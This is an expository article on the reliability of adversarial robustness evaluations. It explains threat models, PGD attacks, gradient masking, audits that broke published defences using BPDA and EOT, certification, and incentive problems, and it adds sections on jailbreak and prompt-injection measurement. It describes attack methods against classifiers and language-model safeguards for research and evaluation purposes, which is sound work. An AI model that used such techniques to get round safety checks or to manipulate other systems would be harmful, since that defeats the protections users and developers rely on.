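# Can adversarial robustness evaluations be trusted when defenders and attackers belong to one research community?

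## How a robustness claim is tested

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct outputs when someone deliberately alters its inputs to make it fail. Research on it grew rapidly with image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy et al., 2013) reported that a change too small for a person to see could make a classifier put a picture in a different class, and called the altered pictures adversarial examples. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) described the changes as small but "intentionally worst-case".

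Researchers have since proposed many defences, which are methods meant to make a model withstand such attacks, and other researchers have broken many of them. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, wrote that most papers proposing a defence soon turn out to be wrong. One reason is that robustness depends on how a model performs in the worst case. Ordinary accuracy can be measured by running a few thousand pictures through the model and counting the correct answers. But a system that fails on one input in a billion will almost certainly pass a random test, since a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting the failure. A tester therefore has to search for failures deliberately, as an attacker would.

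### What the attacker may do

A typical claim is that a defended model keeps 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, when an attacker changes each pixel by at most 8/255. This limit is part of the threat model, the description of what the attacker knows, is allowed to change and wants to achieve.

A digital picture stores each pixel as three numbers (red, green, blue) between 0 and 255. A limit of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each number by at most 8, about 3% of the range. The attacker may change every number at once, which means all 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 picture of 32 by 32 pixels. The limit is written $\lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty \le 8/255$, where $x$ is the original picture, $x'$ is the altered one, and the left-hand side is the largest single change. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of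 defended models, uses this limit for CIFAR-10 and half of it for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. Such limits come from earlier researchers, who chose them so that the picture's true class should stay the same.

Carlini and colleagues concede that limits of this kind are artificial. Somebody disguising a malicious program does not care how many bytes change as long as the program still runs. They defend the convention on the grounds that a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against realistic ones too, and that a precise limit makes a claim falsifiable. A precise limit also exposes impossible claims. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, noticed that Shaham, Yamada and Negahban had reported 70% accuracy at a limit of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker who may change every pixel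 value by 0.5 can turn any picture into a plain grey rectangle, which no classifier can label better than by guessing.

In most tests of defences, an attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label. Some attacks aim for one chosen wrong label, which is harder.

The attacker's knowledge matters just as much. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's design, its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the defence. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most send inputs and see the outputs. Most serious claims concern the white-box case. This follows Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 argument that a security system should stay safe even if the enemy knows how it works, a principle cryptographers have built on ever since. Cryptographers do keep keys secret, and Carlini and colleagues similarly allow a defence to contain a secret if the defender can easily replace it after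 a leak and an attacker can't work it out by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input meet these conditions, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can find it by subtraction.

A robustness claim has to be tested with an adaptive attack, one designed around the specific defence, because an attacker who knows the defence will design the attack that way. Existing attacks with their default settings were developed against older defences and may fail on a new one for accidental reasons. Researchers can still deceive themselves about whether an attack is adaptive. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) found that researchers commonly reused an attack adapted to a previous defence without asking what it would take to adapt it to their own.

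### Robust accuracy and the search for the worst case

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. For a classifier $f$, test pictures $x_1,\dots,x_n$ with true labels $y_1,\dots,y_n$, and a set $\Delta$ of allowed changes, the exact value is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \mathbf{1}\{f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\}.$$

The term $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong. With the minimum over $\delta$, a picture scores 1 only if every allowed change leaves the label right. The sum averages these scores over the test set. Nobody can compute this average exactly for a network of useful size, because $\Delta$ contains far too many changes to try. Testers instead search for changes that make the label wrong.

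They usually use projected gradient descent, or PGD, in the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard. It needs a loss function $L$, which grows as the model's output moves away from the true label. The attacker uses the gradient of the loss to find, for each of the 3,072 values in the picture, whether raising or lowering it a little would increase the loss. The attack then goes as follows.

1. Pick a random starting point within the allowed limit around the original picture.
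2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture.
3. Move every value by a small fixed amount $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull back any value that has strayed beyond the limit, and any that has left the range of possible colours. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds, then perhaps start again from a new random point.

Steps 2 to 4 make up one line of algebra, with $\Pi$ for the projection:

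$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(f(x^{t}),y)\big).$$

If a value is originally 120 and can change by at most 8, it may end anywhere from 112 to 128. Suppose the attack starts it at 123, each step is 2, and the gradient keeps pointing upwards. The value goes to 125, then 127, then 129, which the projection cuts back to 128. It stays there unless the gradient reverses.

More steps make an attack stronger, up to a point. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model on adversarial examples, a method known as adversarial training. The same model classified 87.3% of pictures correctly when they were unaltered, 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under twenty.

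Mądry and colleagues thought that an attacker who uses only gradients probably couldn't do much better than PGD. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures and found that the final losses clustered closely. They presented their view as a conjecture, admitted that isolated points with higher loss might exist, and published their models with an invitation to attack them. PGD remains the usual test. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, for example, Durgule (2026) ran twenty steps from each of three random starts and counted the model as failing on a picture if any of the three attacks succeeded.

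### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Suppose a model correctly classifies all 1,000 test pictures before anyone alters them. Attack A causes errors on 400 of them, so the measured robust accuracy is 60%. A second tester runs attack B, which causes errors on 150 of the remaining 600, and the measured accuracy falls to 45%. The model hasn't changed, so its robust accuracy was never above 45%, and the 60% figure depended on attack A as much as on the model. The 45% figure is also only an upper bound, because an attack C may lower it further, possibly to zero. If C finds no new errors, that may only mean that C resembles A and B.

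Any robust accuracy measured with an attack is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) pointed out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that a defender has to show that no attack works, so a single working attack refutes the defence. The attacker's evidence is also much easier to check than the defender's, since anyone with the model can run it on the altered image and see the label.

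Reported robustness depends on how the results of several attacks are combined. Suppose attack A breaks 400 of 1,000 pictures and attack B breaks 300, including 150 that A also breaks. Robust accuracy is then 60% against A alone and 70% against B alone, but only 45% against an attacker who uses both. A paper that lists the two figures side by side hides this, and one that averages them to 65% is worse. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give real figures for a CIFAR-10 model from Mądry's group with a reported robust accuracy of 47.04%. Four attacks, each on its own, left between 44.28% and 53.10%. Counting a picture as broken when any of the four broke it left 44.04%, which is about two dozen fewer pictures in a test set of 10,000 than the strongest single attack left. The model is one of the more robust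 ones, and its drop of three points from the reported figure is modest for this field.

### Gradient masking

PGD follows the gradient, so it fails if the gradient is zero, random or in the wrong direction, even though adversarial examples still exist. This is called gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues use "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking caused by the design of the defence. For instance, a defence may round the input, so that small changes have no effect until they cross a threshold. It may also transform the input at random, or pass it through a very long chain of computations in which the gradient vanishes or explodes.

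Authors can make a gradient-based attack fail without meaning to. Croce and Hein examined a published model whose predictions were so confident that numerical rounding turned nearly all of the gradient into zeros, which made PGD ineffective. They divided the model's class scores by a constant. This changed no predictions, since the highest score stayed the highest, but PGD now measured the model's weakness much more accurately.

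Masking does leave traces, because it produces results that would be impossible if the attack were working properly. Athalye and colleagues list five:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than one with many steps.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker has all the same information and more.
- The attack fails on some pictures even with no limit on the change, when the attacker could simply replace the picture with one from another class.
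- Random tries within the limit (100,000 of them, say) turn up adversarial examples where the gradient-based attack found none.
- A larger limit does not raise the attacker's success rate.

One model in Croce and Hein's tables shows the black-box sign, in which an attack that ignores gradients succeeds more often than attacks that use them. Xiao and colleagues built the model around a component that makes its output jump when the input changes slightly, and they reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%. Of three gradient-based attacks, one failed on every input, and the others reduced accuracy to 39.99% and 32.34%. A black-box random-search attack reduced it to 20.44%.

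Comparing gradient-free attacks with gradient-based ones is easy, and researchers still do it. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026), which studies an older family of classifiers, found a gradient-free attack weaker than PGD on every model type except one, and attributes the exception to gradient masking. Finding no sign of masking is weaker evidence than finding one, though, because defences that act at random can also defeat gradient-free attacks, and Athalye and colleagues warned that their signs of masking may not catch every case. *Auto-ART* (2026), a survey of the literature, found no single procedure that covers all settings.

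### The 2019 guidelines

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* gives advice based on this experience. Its nine authors worked at Google Brain, MIT and the University of Tübingen, and they included people who had developed defences and people who had attacked them. Nicolas Papernot had proposed defensive distillation, a defence that his co-author Nicholas Carlini then attacked with David Wagner. Aleksander Mądry and Dimitris Tsipras had helped to develop the adversarial training described above.

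Guidelines for testing robustness ask authors, above all, to try as hard as they can to break their own defence. If an attack fails, they should assume the attack was flawed until they have shown otherwise. They should state a precise threat model in which the attacker knows the defence, and attack the complete system, not just a convenient part of it. Besides the attack they used in training, they should test with at least one attack that needs no gradients, one that sees only the final label, and one that reuses adversarial examples made on a similar model.

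The next checks are on the attacks themselves. Doubling the number of steps should not increase the success rate; if it does, the attack stopped too early. Accuracy should fall to zero as the limit on changes to the input grows. Authors should also report accuracy on unaltered inputs, since a defence that ruins the model is of little use, and they should count a picture as a success for the attacker if any of the attacks works on it. They should publish every setting, the code and the trained model. If someone has already cut a rival defence's accuracy from 99% to 80%, authors should compare their results with the 80%.

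Carlini and colleagues call the checklist neither necessary nor sufficient, and say that a worthless defence could satisfy every item. The following year, Croce and Hein found that papers that tried to follow the guidelines could still get the evaluation wrong. Carlini and colleagues included each item because they knew of a broken evaluation it would have caught, so the list is limited to mistakes that this circle of researchers had already seen.

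### Certificates

Certificates provide a different kind of evidence. A certificate is a proof that no change within a given distance alters the model's output on a given input, and certificates together yield a lower bound on robust accuracy. In the most flexible method, randomised smoothing, the tester runs the model on many noisy copies of the input and counts each output as a vote. If one class wins by a wide enough margin, a theorem guarantees, with high probability, that the winner stays the same within a radius of $\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\big)$, where $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise, $p_1$ a cautious low estimate of the winner's share, $p_2$ a cautious high estimate of the runner-up's, and $\Phi^{-1}$ the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma=0.5$ and shares of 90% and 10%, the radius is about 0.64. In the best cases, the certified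 lower bound is close to the accuracy measured under attack. Croce and Hein mention a classifier of handwritten digits with a proven robust accuracy of 93.32%, and their attacks left 93.96%, so the true figure lies between the two. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position*, a paper on certified robustness, why certificates do not amount to security. A certificate proves only that the answer will not change, so a wrong answer can have one, and so can a picture that an attacker has already altered. It also holds for only one way of measuring distance. The 0.64 above is a straight-line distance over the whole picture, and a shift of 8/255 in all 3,072 values comes to 1.74, well beyond that radius. Certified radii are often too small to rule out invisible changes, and computing them takes a lot of processing. An attacker who can see the certificates can use them to guide the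 search for a successful attack, and users who hear the word "guarantee" may drop other precautions.

### Language models

Attacks on language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, fit the same scheme less well. A jailbreak is an input a user enters to make a model produce what its developers trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker is usually a third party who plants text in a web page, e-mail or other material the model will read, to make it act against its user's wishes. The model cannot reliably distinguish this text from its instructions.

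Attacks on language models have no agreed limit comparable to 8/255 for images. An attacker may write whatever fits into the input, so a threat model has to limit other things, such as the number of attempts, the computing time or access to the model's weights. Gradients are also awkward to use, because words cannot be changed by small amounts. Finally, a person or another program has to judge whether an answer gives the attacker what they wanted, whereas an image classifier's label can simply be checked against the correct one.

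The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the goal. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, so the measured attack success rate is a lower bound on what the best attack could achieve, and a low rate shows only that the attacks tried did badly. The rate also depends on how many attempts are allowed. If each attempt succeeds 5% of the time, independently of the others, an attacker with fifty attempts has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once, so a paper that reports 5% and one that reports 92% may be describing the same model.

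### Who tests first

For both images and text, the people who built a defence by default also invent the attacks that test it, tune them and decide when to stop. They have the code and the trained model first, and they need a robustness figure to submit the paper. Independent re-evaluation, in which other people test the defence, comes later, if at all. In 2019 Carlini and colleagues counted one paper that set out to re-test earlier defences for every ten that proposed new ones. One re-testing paper can cover a dozen defences, so the ratio does not mean that nine in ten go unchecked. But when a defence first appears in print, its reported robust accuracy is usually its accuracy against attacks run by the people who built it.

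## Why authors under-test their own defences

The people who build a defence understand it best and get the first chance to break it, yet they often miss weaknesses that others soon find. Nicholas Carlini wrote *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* (2020) just after he and three colleagues had broken thirteen published defences. He argues that this happens because good evaluations are difficult, qualified reviewers are scarce, and authors have little to gain from testing hard.

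### Carlini's three causes

Ten of the thirteen papers included an adaptive attack on their own defence, which Carlini counts as a big improvement on earlier years. But the attacks were too weak, and when they failed the authors concluded that the defences worked. Gradient masking was a well-known trap by then, and the authors argued at length that it did not explain their results, but Carlini found that it did. He adds that people who come from machine learning find the security mindset hard to adopt, because they are used to improving a system until it works rather than looking for inputs that break one that already seems to work.

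Two years later, *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* described a way to catch a weak attack. The tester alters the defended network slightly, so that every picture is certain to have an adversarial example, and runs the attack on the altered network. If the attack finds none, its failure on the original network is no evidence of robustness. For eleven of thirteen published defences, the original evaluation failed this check, while stronger attacks that break the same defences passed it. The check would have warned the defenders without requiring them to invent a better attack.

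Carlini's point about reviewers is mostly that there are too many defences for every one to reach somebody who knows how to evaluate it. He counted between fifty and a hundred submitted defences at each of the then-latest rounds of ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the main machine-learning conferences. Suppose a conference receives 75, and each has a 5% chance (an invented figure) of reaching no qualified reviewer. The chance that this happens to at least one is then about 98%, and on average it happens to nearly four. Reviewers also have a harder job than authors, since they must judge from a paper whether somebody else's attack was strong enough. The shortage continued after 2020 and extends beyond machine-learning conferences. Carlini (2024), in *yet another broken defense*, complained that IEEE S&P, a leading security conference, had again accepted a defence with mathematically impossible claims.

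The remaining cause is that authors have an incentive not to break their own defences. Someone who spends six months on a defence and then breaks it has a negative result, which conferences don't publish. Carlini says he does not think anyone sets out to do a bad evaluation. But strong attacks take time, and no one requires authors to run them.

According to Carlini, reviewers also discourage modest claims by rejecting good papers that claim robustness only under a restricted threat model, while accepting papers that claim it under all threat models. He thinks basically any paper that makes the broader claim is wrong.

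The essay is one experienced attacker's judgement and does not measure how much each cause contributes. Carlini and his colleagues also picked the thirteen defences because they looked interesting, so the failure of these thirteen does not show how often published defences fail in general.

### How weak tests fill the literature

An example with invented numbers shows how much the strength of the test matters. Suppose researchers propose 2,000 defences, 5% of them robust and the rest broken. Robust defences pass any test. Of the broken ones, 60% pass a weak test and 5% pass a strong one. Authors publish every defence that passes.

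| | Weak test | Strong test |
|---|---|---|
| Robust defences that pass | 100 | 100 |
| Broken defences that pass | 1,140 | 95 |
| Share of all proposals that pass | 62% | 9.75% |
| Share of passing claims that are true | 8% | 51% |

If $r$ is the share of proposals that are robust and $q$ is the share of broken ones that pass, the share of published claims that are true is

$$\frac{r}{r+(1-r)\,q}.$$

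About one in twelve published defences works if papers use the weak test, compared with about half if they use the strong test. These figures assume that 5% of proposed defences are robust. That is a guess, but the gap remains if the assumption changes. If 20% are robust, the shares are 29% and 83%.

An author does not know in advance whether the defence is robust. On the same figures, a weak test gives the author a 62% chance of getting a paper, while a strong test gives less than 10%.

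Careful authors do not solve the problem as long as others test weakly. Suppose one group of authors puts 2,000 proposals through the weak test and another group puts 2,000 through the strong one. The first group publishes 1,240 papers. The second publishes only 195, because it finds that most of its defences are broken and doesn't submit them. Weak testers therefore write 86% of the literature, and only 14% of all published claims are true, even though nobody in this example is dishonest.

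Real authors also revise defences that fail and test them again, which most would call ordinary research. But suppose an author tries three versions of a broken idea, and each has an independent 60% chance of passing the weak test. The chance that at least one passes is 94%, compared with 14% under the strong test.

### Interest, method and social ties

Testing by outsiders may not solve the problem of under-testing, because outsiders can lack independence too. They may gain or lose by the result, although this conflict is plainest when authors test their own defence. Different testers may also know the same attacks and so miss the same weaknesses, even if they have never met and have no stake in the outcome. Finally, testers and authors may be friends, former colleagues or rivals, and they may review each other's papers.

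It is easy to overlook that two testers may depend on the same methods when they work at different universities. If each examines the same 100 broken defences and misses 30, the value of the second test depends on how much their misses overlap. If the misses are independent, the second tester catches 70% of those the first missed, leaving 9 undetected. If the misses coincide, all 30 remain undetected and the second tester adds nothing. With five such testers, about one broken defence in 400 would go undetected if their misses were independent, compared with 30 in 100 if they coincided.

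Testers probably share some blind spots but not all. Suppose 15 of the 100 defences resist every known attack, and each tester independently misses another 15. Together, two testers would miss about 18. Adding more testers would bring this closer to 15, but getting below 15 would require a new attack.

Software engineers have tested whether people who work independently make independent mistakes. They had proposed making critical programs safer by having several teams write the same program, then running all the versions together and taking a vote on their outputs. Voting helps only if the versions rarely fail together. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the assumption that versions fail independently and rejected it at the 99% confidence level. In the experiment, 27 programmers wrote 27 versions from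 the same requirements, and each version went through a million automated tests, according to Ganssle, the editor of *The Embedded Muse*. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reports that the individual versions, which came from two universities, were extremely reliable, but that several failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict.

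The result applies to attackers only by analogy, because those programmers were building software, while attackers search for faults. But the programmers worked separately, whereas attackers read each other's papers and run each other's code, which gives them more ways to miss the same faults.

Shared code alone can spread a mistake. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, summarise a comparison of 102 attacks on nine networks, with an equal computing budget for each. They scored each attack by how close it came to the best combined result of all the attacks, with 100% for a match. APGD, a variant of PGD, scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 with the code from one public library and 26% with the code from another. Cinà and colleagues trace such differences to details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss function. Two laboratories that install the weaker version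 will confirm each other's results, and both will overestimate the robustness of whatever they test.

The comparison has its own conflict of interest. Cinà and colleagues name four attacks as consistently the best, and two of them, Cinà and Pintor, helped to develop one of those attacks. This doesn't make the ranking wrong, and the group publishes it online and lets others add attacks to it.

Social ties can make a tester too gentle or too harsh. A young researcher may hesitate to embarrass someone who might review their next paper, while a rival may enjoy it. In *Why I attack*, Carlini (2024) gives his side of a public quarrel with Ben Zhao, a University of Chicago professor whose group had published several defences that Carlini broke. Zhao had criticised him on a chat server with 15,000 members, and Carlini responded on his website, naming Zhao. Before publishing his latest attack, though,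 he had sent Zhao's group a draft to check for errors. Readers who know of the quarrel may wonder about the motive for the attack, but they can judge whether it works without knowing the motive, because other people can run it and should get the same result.

### What attackers gain

Attackers have interests too. Carlini writes that he attacks systems mainly because it is fun, and that a defence is "just a puzzle waiting to be solved", though he also thinks the work is important. For most researchers, breaking a well-known defence also leads to a publication, while spending two months failing to break it usually does not. Failed attacks therefore go unreported, just as defenders' negative results do. This hurts the few robust defences most, since readers cannot distinguish a defence that ten teams failed to break from one that nobody tried to.

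If attacks are easier to publish than defences, there should be more attack papers. In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Zhang (2026) sorted the works cited by sixteen papers that systematise knowledge on a topic in AI security or privacy. After removing duplicates, Zhang counted 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. The ratio was 2.10 to 1 at security venues (189 against 90) and 1.12 to 1 at AI venues (332 against 297). All four major security conferences had more attack papers than defence papers, with ratios from 1.95 to 1 at ACM CCS to 3.50 to 1 at USENIX Security. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, where Carlini found expert reviewers scarce, had slightly more defence papers than attack papers.

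Zhang argues that an attack paper can succeed more easily than a defence paper. An attack only has to break one version of one model under favourable conditions, and every new product is a new target. A defence has to work across many models and data sets, and against adaptive attackers, without making the system slower or less useful. Zhang takes seriously the reply that an early surplus of attacks is healthy because a field must learn how systems fail before it can protect them, but answers that attacks overtook defences around 2016 and that the gap was widest in 2021, when research on adversarial examples was no longer new.

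Attack papers outnumber defence papers fairly consistently in this count, but the size of the gap depends heavily on which surveys are included. The count covers citations in sixteen surveys, and Zhang acknowledges that it shows how those surveys present the field rather than everything the field produced. With duplicates included, the surveys cite 787 attack papers and 563 defence papers, a ratio of 1.40 to 1. A survey of black-box attacks by Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, supplies 172 of the attacks and only 5 of the defences. Without it, the ratio drops to 1.10 to 1. A survey of certified robustness supplies 162 of the defences and only 19 of the attacks, and excluding only that survey raises the ratio to 1.92 to 1.

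A surplus of attack papers also does not mean that defences get tested. The 2019 guidelines on evaluating robustness counted only one paper re-testing defences for every ten new defences. Both this count and Zhang's can be right, because the attack papers Zhang counted include privacy attacks and attacks on undefended models.

Zhang says that conferences hold defences to a stricter standard, while Carlini complains that they keep accepting broken ones. Both can be right if reviewers are strict about how much a paper claims but lax about the evidence for it. A reviewer can easily see that a paper promises robustness against only some attackers, and reject it for that. It takes much more expertise to see that the paper tested its defence with too weak an attack.

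### Attack papers overclaim too

Researchers benefit from choosing a weak attack, whether they are testing their own defence or comparing a new attack with an older one. Suya and colleagues surveyed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and found that some new attacks had been compared with older ones that worked under tighter restrictions. In one case, the claimed advance disappeared once they gave the older attack a substitute model, a local stand-in for the target on which an attacker can prepare. *AttackBench* (2024) describes a similar pattern in attacks that use gradients, where each new attack beats its predecessors but under a different set-up. With equal budgets, very few of the more than a hundred implementations it tested outperformed the rest.

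With language models, researchers can even disagree about whether an attack succeeded. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce a published jailbreak that simply translated requests into a rare language and reportedly succeeded 43% of the time. The model answered, but mostly with vacuous or incoherent text. Souly and colleagues suspect that most jailbreak papers substantially exaggerate how well their attacks work, and they attribute much of this to the automatic graders that decide whether an answer counts as a success.

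To check the graders, Souly and colleagues had five people score 1,361 answers from 0 to 1 for how far the jailbreak had worked. The crudest automatic method, which counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, scored 0.48 too high on average. Four other existing graders scored between 0.15 and 0.35 too high, one was too harsh, and one was almost unbiased, as was Souly and colleagues' own. Although they were comparing their own grader with its rivals, they used human judgements as the standard and reported that one rival did nearly as well.

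More recent figures show how much an attack's measured success can depend on the grader. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tried eight attacks on three open models with fifty requests each, or 150 cases per attack. The translation attack had the highest success rate of the eight under phrase matching (144 cases, 96.0%) and the lowest under a language model that graded how specific and convincing the answers were (4 cases, 2.7%). When Nguyen and colleagues read one model's final answers, they found that 31 of 50 simply translated the request back into English.

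They warn that disagreement between graders does not prove which one is wrong, and nobody had validated their stricter grader against human judgement. One attack led another by 32 percentage points under the original settings but trailed it by 50 after they changed how many answers each could try and how the search ran. An author who can choose both the grader and the number of attempts therefore has a lot of influence over which attack wins.

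An even starker case comes from the neighbouring field of membership-inference attacks, which try to determine whether a given text was in a model's training data. Testing these attacks requires some texts that were in the data and some that were not. Researchers built one widely used collection by taking the training texts from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and the others from pages about events from 2023. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) trained a simple program to separate the two groups by their words alone, without using the model under attack. It identified 94.7% of the training texts while wrongly flagging 5% of the others. The best published attack, which did use the model, identified 43.2%. Das and colleagues beat the published attacks on all eight collections they examined, though sometimes by less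 than a point. *Leak It* (2026) repeated the test on the Wikipedia collection and got 90%.

Reported success rates can also be too low. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that most jailbreaks have adjustable settings and that papers tend to report only one configuration. In tests of two families of attacks on three models, the best single configuration had a success rate 18 to 33 percentage points below the share of requests on which at least one configuration succeeded. A paper that counts empty answers as successes may therefore still understate what a persistent attacker could do.

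These errors do not cancel out the defenders' errors and sometimes add to them. Suppose a lenient grader gives an attack a 96% success rate when almost none of the answers are useful. A defence that makes the model begin each answer with an apology would bring the measured rate to zero. Its authors could then report a drop of 96 percentage points, although the attack produced almost nothing useful even without the defence.

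### What a shared community contributes

Drawing attackers and defenders from separate communities could weaken the tests, because an adaptive attack has to fit the particular defence. The tester needs to understand both that defence and how similar ones have failed, and people with that knowledge nearly always work in the field. Mądry, for example, helped to develop one of the few defences that lasted and then joined Carlini in breaking thirteen others. An outsider with no stake in the result and no experience of attacks might well run a standard attack from a public library, possibly the version that scored 26%, instead of designing one for the defence.

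Researchers also share the material needed for testing. Before submitting their paper, Tramèr and colleagues contacted the team behind each of the thirteen defences and offered code or adversarial examples to check the results. All but one team acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply to the first message. Tramèr and colleagues also released the code for every attack, which gives the next defender a stronger starting point but also encourages testing against those same attacks.

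Finally, members of a field have a motive to check each other. A researcher who shows that a rival's defence doesn't work gains a publication and some reputation, whereas an outsider would gain little. Researchers have the same motive to check attacks. AI security and safety researchers exposed inflated jailbreak results and uninformative membership tests, and Tramèr has shown flaws in both defences and attacks. A tester's stake in the result is therefore useful, provided that different testers have opposing interests and others can check the evidence.

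Attackers pick defences that are famous, look interesting or come with usable code, and leave the others alone. There are also few attackers. Carlini says he has co-authored more attacks on defences against adversarial examples than everyone else in the community combined. If he is right, most published attacks on such defences share an author, and a weakness that he and his co-authors tend to overlook may stay undiscovered for a long time.

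## The 2018 and 2020 audits of published defences

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) re-tested ten detectors, which are programs meant to recognise and reject adversarial examples. They took the detectors from the first seven papers to propose them, and they got past all ten. One detector caught 99% of the adversarial examples that simple attacks produced. Against a stronger attack that took no account of the detector, it caught 81%, while also rejecting 28% of ordinary pictures. An attack designed to evade the detector defeated it completely. Seven of the ten detectors had no public code, even after Carlini and Wagner asked for it, so they rebuilt those seven before testing.

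Two more audits followed, in 2018 and 2020, and by then defenders had begun to test harder.

### Nine defences from ICLR 2018

Athalye and colleagues counted thirteen defence papers at ICLR 2018 and tested all nine that claimed white-box robustness without offering certificates. The papers they left out included two with certificates and one that claimed only black-box robustness. Their audit was therefore close to a census of uncertified white-box defences at that conference. It also covered a method that its authors said was not intended as a defence, although they argued that it detected adversarial examples and was hard to evade.

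Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partly, using the threat model each defence's authors had stated. Athalye put the results on a web page within days of the conference's announcement. The news soon reached readers outside the field, when Bio-IT World's *AI Has a Hallucination Problem Thats Proving Tough to Fix* (2018) repeated a Wired report that defences from Google, Amazon and others were vulnerable.

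Athalye and colleagues sorted obfuscated gradients into three types: shattered gradients, caused by steps such as rounding; stochastic gradients, caused by randomised defences; and vanishing or exploding gradients, caused by very long computations. They relied mostly on two techniques to overcome all three.

### A substitute for the backward pass

To get a gradient, a program first runs the network forwards, from the picture to the class scores. It then works backwards through the layers to compute how much each pixel value affects the loss. If one layer has no usable derivative, the calculation fails there and the attacker gets no gradient for the pixels.

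Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) lets an attacker work around a layer that breaks the gradient. The attacker runs the real defence on the forward pass, but replaces that layer with a smooth function of roughly the same shape on the backward pass. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong at every step, so the attack may need more steps, but it still leads to an adversarial example. Limiting the substitution to the backward pass matters, because when Athalye and colleagues used the smooth function in both directions, the attack was many times weaker against one defence and useless against another.

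They used BPDA to break thermometer encoding, a defence by Buckman, Roy, Raffel and Goodfellow. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, like the column in a thermometer. With ten levels, digit $k$ of the code for a value $x$ between 0 and 1 is

$$\tau(x)_k=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x>k/10,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

An input value of 0.68 is encoded as 1111110000. Raising it to 0.69 leaves the code unchanged, so the gradient is zero. Raising it to 0.71 turns the seventh digit into a one, and an attacker who may change each value by up to 0.031 (about 8/255) can do that. But the attacker can't tell from the zero gradient that the digit would change, or whether the change would help the attack.

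The substitute for digit $k$ is $\min(\max(x-k/10,\,0),\,1)$, which is zero until the pixel reaches the threshold and then rises steadily. For a pixel value of 0.68, the ten digits become 0.58, 0.48, 0.38, 0.28, 0.18, 0.08 and four zeros. The first six now rise and fall with the pixel, so the attacker has a gradient to follow. This gradient is only a rough guide, since the seventh digit, the next to flip, still has a slope of zero. But the attack changes thousands of values at once and checks the real code at every step, and the rough gradient was enough for it to work.

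Buckman and colleagues had built an adaptive attack for their encoding, and the defended model kept 50% accuracy against it. BPDA reduced this to 0% at the same perturbation limit and to 1% at half that limit. Buckman and colleagues had also reported 80% accuracy when they combined the encoding with adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues got the same 80% with the original attack but 30% with BPDA, which is lower than adversarial training achieves without the encoding.

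The defenders' own results already showed the black-box sign of masking, because adversarial examples made on a different model had reduced the combined defence's accuracy to 67%. Inexperience does not explain why the test fell short, since Ian Goodfellow, one of the defenders, had worked on adversarial examples since at least 2014 and later helped write the 2019 guidelines.

### Averaging over randomness

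Against a random defence the attacker faces a different problem. Each run gives a gradient, but one that is correct only for that run's random choices. Expectation over Transformation, or EOT, averages the gradient over many runs. If $t$ is a random transformation of the picture and $f$ the classifier, then

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big]=\mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big].$$

The attacker wants the left-hand side, the direction that changes the defence's average output, and can estimate it from the right-hand side by sampling some transformations, computing a gradient for each and taking the mean. If a single run gives the right direction for one pixel 60% of the time, and the gradient always has the same size, an attacker who relies on one run is wrong about that pixel 40% of the time. Averaging 101 runs reduces this to about 2%.

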